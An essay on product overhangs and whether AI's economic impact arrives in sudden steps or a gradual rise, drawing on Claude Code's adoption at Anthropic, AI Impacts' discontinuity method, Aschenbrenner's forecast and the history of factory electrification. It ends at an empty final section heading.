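# Product overhangs and the shape of AI's impact: sudden steps or a gradual rise

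## What a product overhang is and what counts as a step

A product overhang is what an artificial intelligence (AI) model can already do but no available product lets people use. The idea matters for forecasting AI's effects on work and the economy. Models improve every few months, and if products lag behind, unused ability builds up. A well-designed product might then make much of it usable at once, causing output to jump. Others see AI as a normal technology, comparable to electricity or the internet. They accept that models may improve in leaps, but expect the effects to arrive gradually because workers, firms and institutions need years to change how they operate.

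### Model, harness and product

A language model takes in text and produces text. Claude, Anthropic's model, can read a description of a bug and write a correction, but on its own it cannot open the file that contains the bug. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding tool, lets the model open and edit files and run programs. When a programmer tells it to fix failing tests, the model runs the tests, reads the errors, searches for the relevant files, edits them and runs the tests again. It receives the result of each action as text and uses it to choose the next one. Anthropic's *How Claude Code works* calls the tools and context around the model the harness. *Finding the Right Fit* (2026), a comparison of several harnesses, also counts memory, permission rules and the policies that decide when to retry or stop as part of the harness.

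The product is what a customer gets, and it consists of a model, a harness, an interface, a price and terms of access. Claude Code runs the same loop in a terminal (a text-only command window), in a desktop app and in the workplace chat service Slack. People use the name "Claude Code" for the whole product, but Anthropic defines it in its glossary as the harness: "Claude Code is the harness; Claude is the model inside it".

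What a model can do depends partly on its harness. *Harness-Bench* (2026) ran ten models in seven harnesses. For nine of the models, the best and worst harness differed by 5.0 to 9.5 points on general tasks, and for the tenth, Qwen, by 39.2. Sometimes the gap comes mostly from how the harness connects to the benchmark. *What Does a Harness Buy?* (2026) cites a harness that scored 19.1% with a minimal connection and 73.4% with a full one. So a claim that a model can already do some task assumes a harness, and the overhang is a guess until someone has shown the ability in at least one.

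### Two overhangs

Boris Cherny, who built the first version of Claude Code while teaching himself to use Anthropic's programming interface, defined product overhang in a Platformer interview, *Claude Code's creator on the end of the software engineer* (2026). When he joined Anthropic in 2024, coding products mostly completed the line a programmer was typing. He and his colleagues felt that the model could do more and that nobody had built a product that used those abilities. He said he still feels this way.

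Another of Cherny's stories shows how hard it is to measure an overhang. He asked Cowork, Anthropic's product for office work, to arrange a trip, and it booked eight flights and five hotels, one of them at about $5,000 a night. Whether a model "can" book travel depends on how many such mistakes a customer will tolerate. Each task has a threshold for reliability, cost or ease of use, and hardly anyone will use a tool that doesn't meet it. An ability that falls short of the threshold needs a better model, or a harness that catches the mistakes, rather than a new product.

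OpenAI uses a broader term, "capability overhang". Its report *AI for self empowerment* (January 2026) defined this as the gap between what AI systems can do and the value that most people, businesses and countries capture from them. A companion OpenAI report, *Ending the Capability Overhang* (2026), defined it as the gap between what AI tools can do and how typical users use them. The two definitions are not equivalent, since a person can use a tool heavily and get little from it. The first is more useful here because it covers every way in which AI's abilities can go to waste.

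On that version, a capability overhang includes the product overhang plus the products that people have but barely use, or use without much benefit. For example, firms pay for data analysis in ChatGPT, but by OpenAI's count, 19% of active users on its paid business plan had never used it. The product overhang for that task has closed, but for those users the capability overhang may be as wide as it was before the feature came out. A launch by itself only makes a product available, and the capability overhang shrinks when people start to use the product and benefit from it.

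### From a new method to a changed economy

The terms for what happens after a launch come from research on how innovations spread. *AI as Normal Technology* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2025), by the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, applies them to AI. Invention is the development of a new method, such as a large language model. Innovation turns the method into a product that consumers or businesses can use. Adoption is the decision of one person, team or firm to use it, and diffusion is the social process through which adoption spreads, often with changes to organisations, laws and norms. In an example from Jotwell, an online journal of legal scholarship, a new language model is an invention, a legal research tool that runs on it is an innovation, and diffusion happens when law firms take up the tool in large numbers. A single firm's decision to try the tool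 would be adoption.

Deployment, the act of making a capability available, belongs with innovation. A company can switch on a feature for hundreds of millions of people in an afternoon. Narayanan and Kapoor stress that adoption means use, not availability. Much of the disagreement about how fast AI is spreading comes from people confusing figures for availability with figures for use.

Each stage needs its own yardstick. Narayanan, in *AI as Normal Technology*, a set of slides for a World Bank conference, pairs methods with benchmarks, products with uplift studies (which compare professionals working with and without a tool), early adoption with surveys, and later adaptation with economic indicators. A somewhat finer chain helps in following a product's effects:

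| Link | What it counts | Example from software |
|---|---|---|
| Model capability | What the model can do in a good harness | Share of benchmark bugs it fixes |
| Access | Who could use a product today | Programmers with a licence |
| Use | Who does use it, how much and for what | Hours a week with the tool |
| Task output | Pieces of work | Lines of code |
| Finished output | Work that reaches the people it is for | Releases |
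| Firm results | What the firm gains | Revenue, costs, profit |
| Economy-wide productivity and jobs | What the whole economy gains or loses | Output per hour, programmers in work |

A jump at one link doesn't have to produce a jump at the next. If a tool triples the code that programmers write but the same few colleagues still have to check it, the number of releases may barely rise. In principle, a small gain in capability can also carry a tool over a threshold, so that use jumps even though the benchmark score barely changed. A claim that AI's impact jumped is therefore incomplete unless it specifies the link.

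### How large a rise makes a step

A step is a rise in a measured quantity far larger than its earlier trend implies for the interval in which it happens. The research group AI Impacts worked out a way to size such events, which it calls discontinuities, while collecting cases from the history of technology for AI Impacts' *Discontinuous progress investigation* (2015). The size is the number of years by which progress arrived early:

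$$\text{size} = \frac{\text{new value} - \text{last value}}{\text{earlier progress per year}} - \text{years since the last value}$$

Suppose a quantity stood at 600 units five years ago and had been growing by two units a year. Today it stands at 800. The gain of 200 units would have taken 100 years at the earlier rate but took five, so the discontinuity is 95 years. AI Impacts counts discontinuities above ten years as substantial and those above a hundred as large. Those thresholds are of little use for AI products, most of which are only a few years old, but the same calculation works in months.

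A change of slope happens when a quantity starts to climb faster and keeps doing so, without a sudden jump. Land speed records behaved roughly like this. Shortly after the first jet-propelled car, the pace of improvement rose from 1.8 to 164 miles per hour per year, but no single record was more than ten years ahead of the linear trend across all records. A change of slope can matter far more than a step in the long run, and it also gives people time to notice.

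A step and a faster rise are easy to confuse when the data are sparse. Two hypothetical software firms each finish 100 changes a month, and that rate has been growing by one each month. Both adopt a new tool. At the first firm, the rate jumps to 130 in the first month and then goes back to growing by one a month. At the second, the rate grows by four a month from then on.

| | After one month | Months early | After twelve months | Months early |
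|---|---|---|---|---|
| First firm (step) | 130 | 29 | 141 | 29 |
| Second firm (change of slope) | 104 | 3 | 148 | 36 |

The difference between the firms is clear in monthly figures. Someone with only yearly figures would see a step at both firms and think the second firm's was larger. Some of AI Impacts' historical cases have the same problem. Its series for book production has one value every fifty or hundred years, so a "discontinuity" there could have taken decades. Any argument about whether AI's effects will be sudden has to specify a timescale, because a manager with weekly figures would see an eighteen-month rise as gradual, while a historian would see it as sudden.

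A fast S-curve can also look like a step. Adoption often follows a logistic curve, slow at first, fast in the middle and slow at the end. If the share of firms using a tool in eight successive quarters is 1, 2, 4, 7, 14, 24, 39 and 56 percent, the last rise, 17 points in a quarter, looks like a sudden break. It equals about eleven quarters of progress at the rate given by a straight line through the first three values. But nothing new happened in that quarter. The share had been roughly doubling from the start, and by the end its growth was already slowing. On a logistic curve with ceiling $L$ and initial growth rate $k$, the proportional growth rate at any level $y$ is $k(1 - y/L)$, which falls as $y$ rises, so the curve never produces a step relative to its own early exponential growth, however steep its middle.

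Whether a jump counts as a discontinuity can therefore depend on which trend the analyst chooses. Between 1637 and 1876, the tonnage of the Royal Navy's largest warships had eleven discontinuities of more than ten years when measured against linear or exponential trends, and none against a hyperbolic one. According to its *Methodology for discontinuous progress investigation*, AI Impacts assumes linear or exponential growth unless the data clearly follow another shape, favours exponential when in doubt, and calls a discontinuity "robust" only if it departs clearly from a well-established trend. Two other rules bear directly on AI. A point with fewer than two earlier points cannot count, which rules out measures that begin with the product itself, such as its number of users. A burst of progress that makes up for a lull does not count either, because the formula subtracts the years in which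 nothing happened.

Whether a change counts as a step depends as much on the quantity measured as on the interval. Nuclear weapons put the energy released per weight of explosive about 7,000 years ahead of trend, but AI Impacts found no clear sign that they made explosives more cost-effective. Penicillin was a very effective treatment for syphilis, yet American deaths from the disease show no discontinuity of even ten years. Among the 38 trends it examined, AI Impacts found substantial discontinuities in 13 of 16 measures of a product feature, such as the size of a ship, and in 2 of 6 measures closer to a product's purpose, such as cotton ginned per worker per day. These fractions are weak evidence about technology in general, because AI Impacts chose its cases to find discontinuities and six trends are very few. Still, they fit the idea that jumps are easier to find in what a device can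 do than in what people get out of it.

### Overhang or weak demand

In *How will OpenAI compete?* (2026), the technology analyst Benedict Evans notes that most people who have tried ChatGPT have not made it a daily habit. He calls OpenAI's talk of a capability gap, between what its models can do and how people use them, "a way to avoid saying that you don't have clear product-market fit". A product has product-market fit when plenty of people want it as it stands. Evans thinks a better model might get infrequent users to use the chatbot more, but he finds it at least as likely that they cannot think what to type or that a chatbot is the wrong product for what they need.

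The objection seriously weakens OpenAI's measure of the overhang, which compares typical users with the heaviest ones, because a person whose job involves no data analysis loses nothing by ignoring the feature but still adds to the gap. It weakens Cherny's idea much less. If a chatbot is the wrong product however good the model is, a better product may be missing, which is close to what Cherny means by an overhang. Neither OpenAI nor Cherny can assume that people want the missing product.

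Workarounds are one sign that people want a product that doesn't exist yet. Cherny says that before Cowork existed, somebody installed Claude Code, a programmer's tool that runs in a terminal, to do their tax returns. People don't go to that trouble for something they don't want, but one example doesn't show that many people want it.

A change to a product can also reveal an overhang. *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* (Narayanan and Kapoor, 2025) reports that almost a year after ChatGPT first offered "thinking" models, which reason at length before they answer, fewer than 1% of users chose one on any given day. Then OpenAI released GPT-5 with a switcher that picks the model automatically, and use of the thinking models rose dramatically. This seems to be an overhang that persisted because users had to choose the model themselves. The evidence is weaker than it seems, though,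 because the underlying model changed at the same time and because a default raises use whether or not anyone values the result.

We learn more from whether people keep using a product than from whether they try it. According to Willison, a programmer who writes about AI tools, the Claude Code team gives new features to Anthropic's staff first and releases only those that the staff keep using. This is a useful test, though Anthropic's staff are hardly typical customers. A firm could run a better one by giving a random half of its employees a new interface to the same model and checking the results after six months. If they still used it and finished more work than the other half, the model had already been capable enough and had lacked only a suitable product. If they had stopped using it despite training and a low price, demand was weak, or the model had never been reliable enough for the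 job. If they used it every day but finished no more work than before, the obstacle was at a later stage of the work, where no interface could remove it.

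## The case that new products release impact in steps

Claude Code's first users were Anthropic's own engineers, and how quickly they adopted it is the best evidence that a new product can suddenly let people use abilities a model already had. Nobody had asked Cherny to build a coding tool. He wrote the first version in a couple of days as a small terminal program, so he didn't have to design a user interface. Once the model could run commands on his computer, he asked it what music he was listening to. It wrote a short script in AppleScript, a language he doesn't know, and got the answer from his music player. He told Platformer that he wouldn't have thought of writing code to answer that question.

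Any outside programmer could have built the same thing, since Cherny said he used the same public programming interface as everyone else (Latent Space, *Claude Code*, podcast interview, spring 2025). The tool spread first to the people who sat near him and then to a wider circle of colleagues. In November 2024, two months after the first prototype, his team released a version to the whole company. About 20% of the engineers used it on the first day and 50% by the fifth (Orosz, 2025, *How Claude Code is built*). Cherny remembers the chart of daily users as "vertical" for days.

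These figures probably overstate the product's impact. The engineers worked for the company that made it and paid nothing to use it, and some had been using the prototype for weeks, so use didn't start from zero on the first day. AI Impacts' rules also exclude counts of a product's own users. A fairer measure would be the share of engineers who let any AI tool run commands on their computers. At Anthropic that share was probably close to zero in the summer of 2024, when most coding products only completed lines, so a rise to half within a few months would still count as a step.

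### Four premises

Turning Cherny's idea of a product overhang into an argument for steps takes four premises:

1. Models gain abilities faster than firms build products for them, so unused ability accumulates.
2. Hardly anyone uses a tool for a task until it meets that task's threshold.
3. A software product becomes available to everyone almost at once.
4. Customers rely on the same few models, so a tool becomes good enough for all of them at about the same time.

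If all four hold, a product that crosses a threshold should make use jump, and perhaps output too.

The main reason to expect unused ability to accumulate is that building a product takes time, and models improve in the meantime. *Anthropic PM Reveals How AI Tools Are Reshaping Product Development Cycles* (Hiller, 2026) summarises an essay by Cat Wu, the head of product for Claude Code, who argues that what is possible when a project starts no longer predicts what will be possible when it ends. She cites measurements by the evaluation group METR showing that, in 16 months, the software tasks a Claude model could complete went from those that take a person 21 minutes to those that take nearly 12 hours. A team that fixed its plans at the start of that period would have released a product designed for a much weaker model.

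It is hard to tell from outside how much ability AI models have that no product yet uses. A reader's comment on the Dwarkesh Podcast website argues that if nobody had built coding agents, people would now be wrongly claiming that the best models are useless for coding. People could be making the same mistake about other kinds of work. The comment was a reply to the podcast's host, Dwarkesh Patel, who doubts that there is much unused ability. In *Why I don't think AGI is right around the corner* (Patel, 2025), he reports spending more than a hundred hours building small tools to tidy transcripts, pick out clips and help write essays. He rated the models five out of ten at these jobs and blamed their inability to learn his preferences over time the way an employee does. *Dwarkesh Patel on Continual Learning*, a response to his essay, objects that even if the models never improved, people would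 find many more uses for them by building around what they can do. Patel is looking for an AI that fits a human's job, while the response expects people to reshape the job. Claude Code is good evidence for the second view in programming, but one success there is little evidence that the view also holds for work like tidying transcripts.

Patel's experience supports the premise about thresholds. A model can rewrite a transcript for him, but he still hires a person to do it. He rates the model's work five out of ten, which saves him almost nothing because he needs the employee anyway. If a better tool reached eight, he might stop hiring for that job, and a modest gain in quality would take his use from nearly nothing to every episode.

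ChatGPT is the usual example of fast distribution, having reached 100 million users within two months of its launch. Simo, who runs OpenAI's products, writes in *Closing the capability gap between frontier AI and everyday use in 2026* that more than 800 million people use it each week. Her teams can offer all of them a new feature at once. Claude Code's team released a new version to customers almost every day in 2025. Price still keeps some people out. Early users of Claude Code spent about $6 per day of use, while Cursor, a rival code editor, cost $20 a month.

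The premise that customers cross thresholds together draws on a real difference between AI and human workers. *Organizing Intelligence* (2026), an economics paper, points out that people are good and bad at different things, so an organisation can combine them to cover one another's gaps, whereas copies of a model share the same gaps. If a model misreads scanned invoices, it misreads them in every accounts department that uses it. When a new version reads them correctly, all those departments can have it in the same week. (The paper's own model also allows for a sudden shift towards giant AI firms once AI gets good enough at coordinating.)

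This is the weakest of the four premises, because customers using the same model have different tasks and different tolerance for mistakes. Cherny says that coding is "solved" only for the kind he does, on small and fairly new codebases. He accepts that the model still makes mistakes in codebases as large and complicated as those of his biggest customers. The same product can therefore be past the threshold for a start-up but short of it for NASA, which is also a customer. If customers' thresholds vary widely enough, use will rise gradually even if the product reaches everybody on the same day.

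### Aschenbrenner's sonic boom

In *From GPT-4 to AGI*, the first chapter of his June 2024 essay series *Situational Awareness*, former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner made a different argument for a jump. He thought models were "hobbled", meaning they had abilities they couldn't apply, and that fairly small changes would let them do so. For example, on SWE-bench, a set of real software problems, GPT-4 solved about 2% by itself and 14–23% inside Devin, an early coding agent. He wrote that models still needed to absorb a company's documents and conversations as a new employee does, work on one problem for weeks instead of minutes, and operate a computer as a person would. A model that could do all three would be a "drop-in remote worker", which a firm could take on like a new hire.

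Integrating anything weaker would take what he called "tons of schlep", the tedious work of changing workflows and building infrastructure. He thought this work might well take longer than the remaining improvements to the models. In that case the drop-in worker would arrive while firms were still getting little from its predecessors, and the jump in economic value, which he called a sonic boom, "could be somewhat discontinuous".

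Firms that see the better model coming also have a reason to skip the current one. Suppose a firm would gain $b$ a month from integrating today's model, the work would take $s$ months and cost $C$, and the drop-in worker will arrive in $T$ months and make that work obsolete. Integration pays only if

$$b\,(T - s) > C.$$

If the preparation takes a year, costs $600,000 and then gains the firm $50,000 a month, it pays off only if the AI worker is more than two years away. A firm that expects the worker in 18 months should wait. If many firms reason like this, models improve while their measured effect on the economy stays small, and then the effect arrives all at once. The case for waiting is weaker if the preparation keeps its value. A firm that has put its records in order and written down its procedures would presumably find any later AI worker easier to employ.

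On this argument, slow adoption now makes the later jump bigger, so evidence that firms are struggling to use current models doesn't count against it. The argument depends on whether the drop-in worker really avoids the integration work. Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, describe this as a central disagreement about how fast AI will change the economy. One side thinks that highly capable systems could adapt to each organisation and remove the obstacles to their own deployment. The other side expects regulation, liability and reorganisation to cause delays however capable the systems are. Sarma and colleagues doubt that evidence from today's systems can settle the disagreement, but a partial test is whether each generation of agents needs less preparation than the last. In Cherny's experience, each new Claude model needs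 fewer written instructions to stay on track. This supports Aschenbrenner's argument, but instructions are a small part of what a large firm would have to change.

Aschenbrenner expected AI able to do essentially any remote job by the end of 2027, but wrote that the error bars were large, that progress could stall, and that regulation or social choices could slow the rollout in fields such as medicine and law. A year before his date, parts of the forecast look on track. Cherny says that Claude Code could once run for perhaps 30 seconds before going wrong, and that he now leaves hundreds of agents, sometimes thousands, working for 5 to 20 hours overnight. Willison (2026), in *A Fireside Chat with Cat and Thariq from the Claude Code team*, reports that Claude Tag, an agent that works with staff in Slack, now lands 65% of that team's product engineering pull requests (proposed changes to shared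 code). Aschenbrenner had imagined an agent that would message colleagues on Slack and make pull requests, and at least one team at the company that makes Claude Tag now has something close to that.

The forecast has been less accurate about the path to the drop-in worker, because programmers and software firms didn't skip the intermediate products. Claude Code's revenue was running at more than $500 million a year by September 2025. By February 2026 it accounted for 4% of public commits (saved changes to code) on GitHub, the main site for sharing code, and its daily users had doubled in a month, according to *Head of Claude Code*, an interview published by Lenny's Newsletter. Any value those users have already gained can't be part of a later jump. In programming, something like the drop-in worker has arrived through a series of products, each useful enough to sell. Other office work may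 still follow Aschenbrenner's forecast, since much less of it has gone through those intermediate stages.

### Would competitors drain the overhang?

Companies can see a business opportunity in a visible overhang. If many of them compete to turn the unused ability into products, they should release it gradually, leaving no large stock for any one product to release. Simo describes closing the gap as OpenAI's plan for 2026 and predicts that the company that does it best will lead in AI. Patel thinks models that can learn on the job would bring "a huge discontinuity in the value of the models", partly because every copy could share what the others had learned. But he also expects plenty of warning, because AI companies have an incentive to release innovations quickly, so a broken early version will appear before a good one.

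Defenders of the step view can reply that good products are hard to find. Plenty of money was already going into AI coding tools in early 2025. Cursor, a code editor, was alone worth $9 billion. Cherny says his team would have built that kind of product too if it had wanted broad appeal straight away. He found the terminal version by accident, and even after it had spread through the company, Anthropic debated whether to release it or keep it for its own staff.

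But Claude Code had predecessors. Aider was already a successful coding agent for the terminal, and Devin took on whole tasks, with mixed results. So some of what looks like a sudden discovery was an improvement on existing products. Rivals also caught up quickly, and by that spring OpenAI had its own terminal agent, Codex. *The New Bottleneck in Product Development* (2026) reports that Anthropic built Cowork in 10 to 14 days, after seeing employees use the terminal tool to organise their receipts. A good product may take a long time to find, but once somebody finds it, companies can build and copy it in weeks or months. Use could therefore jump when a new kind of product appears, but unused ability probably doesn't build up for many years beforehand.

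The other reply is that each new model refills the overhang. This is plausible, and it would explain why Cherny sees as much unused ability now as he did in 2024, but it doesn't show that the ability comes out in steps. Suppose models gain ten units of useful ability a month and products lag a year behind, so the overhang is 120 units. If many small products together release ten units a month, the overhang stays at 120, and what people can do with AI rises smoothly, a year late. A step needs one product to release a lot at once. If a single product brought the month's total to 60 units, it would put people five months ahead of the trend. A large, lasting overhang is compatible with either pattern, so the only way to distinguish them is to look at how much ability individual products release.

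Some developers complicate the reply further by designing products for models that don't exist yet. Lenny's Newsletter reports Wu's advice to build products that don't fully work yet, so that they are ready when the next model makes them work. Cherny says Anthropic builds for the model it expects in six months. In Anthropic's *Q&A* with the finance software company Ramp, two of Ramp's technical leaders explain why they, too, refuse to build for today's model. Products designed this way come before the ability they need, which is the reverse of a product overhang. Use may still jump, as many programmers felt it did with coding agents in November 2025, but the trigger could be a new model rather than a new product.

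### The tractor on a "speed run"

Cherny's own historical comparison seems to support a gradual rise. By his account, John Froelich invented the tractor in Iowa in the 1890s, but tractors didn't outnumber horses on American farms until the 1960s, about 70 years later. Farmers needed training, early tractors often cost more than horses, and a machine that worked for wheat might not work for corn. Cherny thinks AI is going through "the same thing on a speed run", with very similar problems.

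A gradual rise that happens ten times as fast, taking seven years instead of seventy, is still gradual. Tractors did have thresholds, but they crossed them one crop at a time, and farms bought them at different dates, so many small steps were spread out over time and added up to a smooth rise.

Some of what held tractors back doesn't apply to AI. Nobody has to manufacture a copy of Claude for each customer, and one new model can improve at many tasks at once, as if one redesign had made the tractor work for wheat, corn and okra. The need to train workers and reorganise their work is harder to avoid. Cherny says the companies that get the most from AI put Claude at the centre of their work, and that "you have to change all the business processes, and that takes time."

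He also gives an example of what happens where there is little to change. He asked a couple of hundred founders at Y Combinator, an investor in very young companies, who had Claude Code write all of their code, and about half raised their hands. When he asked whose code contained nothing written by a model, one person did. These firms usually have only a few people and no old way of working to give up. The show of hands doesn't show how quickly they reached that point, and founders at such an event are about as keen on AI as anyone. Still, they and NASA can buy the same product, so the difference in how they use it has to come from the customers.

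### Use jumps more easily than output

Half of Anthropic's engineers were using Claude Code within five days, but they were still giving it less than half of their work. Cherny has said that the model was still poor at coding in late 2024. He mostly used the tool for routine commands and for managing versions of his code, while some colleagues had it write tests, where mistakes mattered less. When Anthropic released Claude Code to the public in February 2025, it wrote perhaps 10% of his code. That spring he and Wu guessed that the tool had written about 80% of its own code, with a lot of human review. Lichtenberg (2026) reported in *The head of Claude Code hasn't 'written a line of code'* that by June 2026 Cherny had not written a line by hand for eight months. These are rough estimates from people who sell the product, and the 10% and the 80% don't measure quite the same thing. Even so,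 it seems clear that most of the engineers tried the tool long before it did most of their coding.

The figures for output also cover months rather than days. Orosz reports that pull requests per engineer at Anthropic rose by 67% while the engineering staff doubled. New employees usually lower the average while they learn the job, so this rise is impressive. ZenML's *Building Claude Code*, a later summary of Cherny's account, puts the total productivity gain since launch at 150%. Neither figure separates the product's effect from that of the better models Anthropic released during the same period, and more pull requests may not improve what customers get. The gains also varied widely. According to vladg's *Insights on Claude Code (from Latent Space Podcast)*, Cherny thought the tool had doubled his own productivity, while some engineers had become ten times as productive and others had gained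 only 10%, depending on how well they had adapted to it.

So the argument from product overhangs supports jumps in use, mainly among people who do similar work and can change how they do it without asking anyone. Anthropic's experience looks more like a change in the growth rate of output than a jump. Output would jump only if a tool did a large share of the work from its first day, and colleagues or other tools could check and release the extra work as fast as it arrived. Claude Code met neither condition in November 2024, but Aschenbrenner's drop-in worker would meet both, because he defines it as something that does the whole job.

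## The case that adoption and institutions smooth the curve

Narayanan and Kapoor don't expect anything like Aschenbrenner's drop-in worker. In *AGI is not a milestone* (May 2025), they write that they are "extremely skeptical" that AI agents could replace employees without careful testing and changes to a firm's workflows. They think no level of capability will have sudden economic effects, not even artificial general intelligence (AGI), often defined as AI that outperforms people at a wide range of tasks. In their April 2025 essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, they predict that AI will transform the economy over decades.

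Narayanan and Kapoor say their argument would hold even if progress in AI methods became arbitrarily fast. Interest in their essay rose when GPT-5 disappointed many people in 2025, but in *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, they told these new supporters that they might have misunderstood it. They wrote that neither a weak model nor a breakthrough tomorrow should change how sympathetic anyone is to their view. An impressive new model or product is therefore evidence against them only if people put it to productive use much faster than they did earlier technologies.

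### A speed limit at each stage

Proponents of this view see a limit on speed at every stage between a new method and a changed economy. Their argument depends least on a limit at the invention stage. Researchers tend to crowd around popular ideas, and the AI field neglected neural networks for decades, but models have kept improving despite this herding. In *Did Google’s AI agents really build an operating system for $916?*, Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) criticise Google's evidence for that claim but accept that agents can now work on some tasks for very long periods without getting stuck.

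Turning a model into a reliable product takes longer because some mistakes are expensive and appear only in real use. AlphaZero, a game-playing program, became better at chess than any human within hours by playing against itself. Self-driving cars improve in a similar loop, in which better software lets them drive in more places and the added data improves the software. But that process has taken more than two decades because engineers could expand road testing only as far as safety allowed. Office work has a milder version of the problem. Much of what employees know is unwritten, and firms may refuse to share sensitive records with an AI company, so a product may have to learn each firm's practices separately.

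Once a product works, people still need time to learn what it is good for. In August 2024, 40% of American adults used generative AI, but its use accounted for only 0.5–3.5% of working hours. Narayanan and Kapoor put the resulting gain in labour productivity at 0.125–0.875 percentage points. That range implies that AI raised output by about a quarter in the hours when people used it. Even if AI had doubled output in those hours, the total gain would have been at most 3.5%.

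Adoption is slower still where mistakes are dangerous, and hospitals have good reason to be careful. Epic, a maker of hospital software, built a tool to predict sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The tool did well in internal tests but missed two-thirds of cases in hospitals. One of its inputs was whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics, so in testing it had partly been detecting diagnoses doctors had already made.

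The last stage, in which organisations, laws and norms change, is the least predictable because it often requires many parties to agree. The guide gives the example of air traffic control, which still used mid-twentieth-century technology in 2025 although the drawbacks of not modernising had become obvious. The stages also delay one another. In his World Bank slides, Narayanan argues that AI has finished learning from the internet and now has to learn by doing, which means that people have to use the current products before better ones can be built.

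Delays in adoption smooth the curve only if they differ between firms. If every firm needed ten years to adapt to a new product, output would stay flat for ten years and then jump. Narayanan and Kapoor expect the delays to differ, because each sector has its own obstacles and useful products may reach sectors at vastly different times. They also expect tasks to become cheap once they are automated, so that people move to tasks AI can't yet do. If they are right, the premise that customers cross their thresholds together is false for most of the economy, even if it is true of programmers.

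### Deployment is not diffusion

The guide argues that "deployment is not diffusion", because the release of an AI feature doesn't show how long people use it or what they use it for. It is responding to enthusiasts, who often treat instant releases as evidence of rapid adoption.

Narayanan and Kapoor are especially critical of a popular chart that compares ChatGPT's first two months with the much slower starts of Instagram, Netflix and Spotify. Social networks start slowly because they are of little use until your friends join. Netflix launched with a limited catalogue and a subscription fee, and Spotify was invitation-only at first. ChatGPT was useful and famous from the start, and two months was too short for anyone to reorganise their work around it. They write that a year later it had apparently grown only from 100 million users to 200 million, although OpenAI's later counts show that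 this slowdown didn't last.

AI feels sudden even if its diffusion is slow. Narayanan and Kapoor first attributed this feeling to a cognitive bias that makes current changes seem bigger than those people have already adapted to. They now think there is a better explanation. In the 1990s, a family might have heard about the internet years before it could afford a computer, and tried it at work or at a friend's house in the meantime. When the family got dial-up, it was slow and there were few websites, so they had time to learn.

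A new AI feature reaches everyone at once. As soon as people hear about it, they have to decide whether to use it, often while others warn that they will be left behind. Most of the time they decide against it. Someone who makes a decision like this every week will feel that AI is advancing very fast even if their work has hardly changed.

This is a plausible account of the feeling, but it concedes to the other side that slow deployment no longer spreads out the adoption of AI software. Narayanan and Kapoor think this change probably made diffusion only slightly faster. The effect was clearly larger for Anthropic's engineers, who had the skills to use Claude Code and didn't need anyone's permission. In groups like that, diffusion can follow deployment almost immediately, so the case for a gradual rise depends on how rare such groups are.

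### Electric motors in factories

The classic example of slow diffusion is the electrification of American factories, which the economic historian Paul David described in 1990. According to History News Network, light bulbs were available by 1879 and New York and London had generating stations by 1881, yet in 1900 there was little sign that electricity was making business more efficient. In 1899, 3% of American homes had electric light and electric motors supplied under 5% of the mechanical power in factories, according to *The Dynamo & the Computer*, an online summary of David's paper. Both shares took about two more decades to pass 50%.

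A steam-powered factory ran on one huge engine, which turned shafts, and belts carried the power from the shafts to the machines. Builders stacked the floors to keep the shafts short. When owners first bought electric motors, many kept the shafts and belts and changed only the source of power. Engineers called this group drive, and it saved little. The large savings came with unit drive, in which every machine had its own motor. Without heavy shafts overhead, factories could be lighter and have a single storey. Managers could arrange machines in the order the work required and stop one section for repairs without stopping the rest.

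Engineers understood these advantages by 1900, but most owners had good reasons to wait. *The Dynamo, the Computer, and ChatGPT*, an essay on what this history implies for AI, quotes David's main explanation, "the unprofitability of replacing still serviceable manufacturing plants". The first well-designed electric factories appeared in growing industries such as tobacco and transport equipment, which needed new buildings anyway. Architects and engineers also had to work out the new designs one site at a time, and electricity became cheaper only after about 1914.

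When the gains finally came, they were large. Productivity growth in American manufacturing was about five percentage points a year higher in 1919–29 than in the decade before, enough to leave productivity about 60% above its old trend after ten years. David linked roughly half of the increase in growth to electric motors. Mass immigration had also stopped and wages were rising, which pushed firms to manage their workers differently. *From Shafts to Wires* (Devine, 1983) argues that getting more output from the same labour and capital mattered more than saving energy.

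So the history of electricity supports a long delay better than a gentle rise. For about forty years electricity had little measurable effect on productivity, and then productivity growth rose sharply. Anyone who judged electricity by the productivity figures in 1915 would have badly underestimated it, and the same could be true of AI.

Firms adopting AI need to redesign work, as factories did with electric power. A firm that gives its staff a chatbot but leaves its procedures unchanged has done something close to group drive. Firms also have to discover by trial how best to reorganise. But they don't have to pay for new buildings to use Claude. A new competitor in 1910 needed a new plant, whereas a new software firm needs a few people and a subscription. A start-up can organise itself around AI from its first day, as the founders Cherny spoke to had done.

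One difference should slow AI adoption. Steam engines and old buildings eventually wore out, so owners had to decide what to replace them with. David pointed out that a firm's data and procedures don't physically wear out, so nothing forces the firm to redesign them. A bank can keep using the same approval process for fifty years. On balance, I expect new firms to move much faster than the factories David studied, while old firms may be no faster unless competitors push them.

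### Must products learn inside real organisations?

How fast firms can adapt also depends on how much a model can learn before they deploy it. Narayanan and Ajeya Cotra, then an adviser at the grant-making organisation Open Philanthropy, debated this in *Does AI Progress Have a Speed Limit?* (2025) for the magazine Asterisk. Narayanan argued that AI can learn to handle unusual cases without programmers writing a rule for each one, but that much of this learning has to happen in real organisations doing real tasks.

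Cotra thought practice in other areas might replace most of the training on real work. Companies could train a model on games, code and simulations, where data is easy to get, until it became good at learning. After ten million rounds of video games, she suggested, it might need 10,000 examples of real legal work to become a lawyer, instead of ten million. She also doubted that reliability was a separate problem that firms would have to solve slowly. Models might lack just one or two abilities, such as noticing their own mistakes and learning from few examples, and might become reliable once they had them.

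Narayanan replied that a long wait was the most likely outcome but "not logically required". He accepted that strong transfer from games to open-ended tasks would count against his speed limit. An agent that could plan a wedding or shop reliably would also count against it, even if it was too slow and expensive to sell, because he didn't expect cost to remain a barrier for long. He also said that a general assistant that could send emails and book flights out of the box in 2025 or 2026 would be a big shift.

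The record since then is mixed. Claude can work on code for many hours without help, but Cotra's argument should apply best to code, because code can be tested automatically and mistakes are usually easy to undo. Travel is a harder case, and the trip Cowork booked for Cherny is not really the kind Narayanan had in mind.

Narayanan tends to argue both that products improve through use in real organisations and that this process is slow. Claude Code's history also supports the first claim but not the second. Anthropic's engineers used it for months before customers could, and the team could change it every day and hear from colleagues within hours. Learning through use took two decades for self-driving cars because testing was dangerous and slow, but it may take only months where testing is quick and safe.

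### Fast adopters and slow institutions

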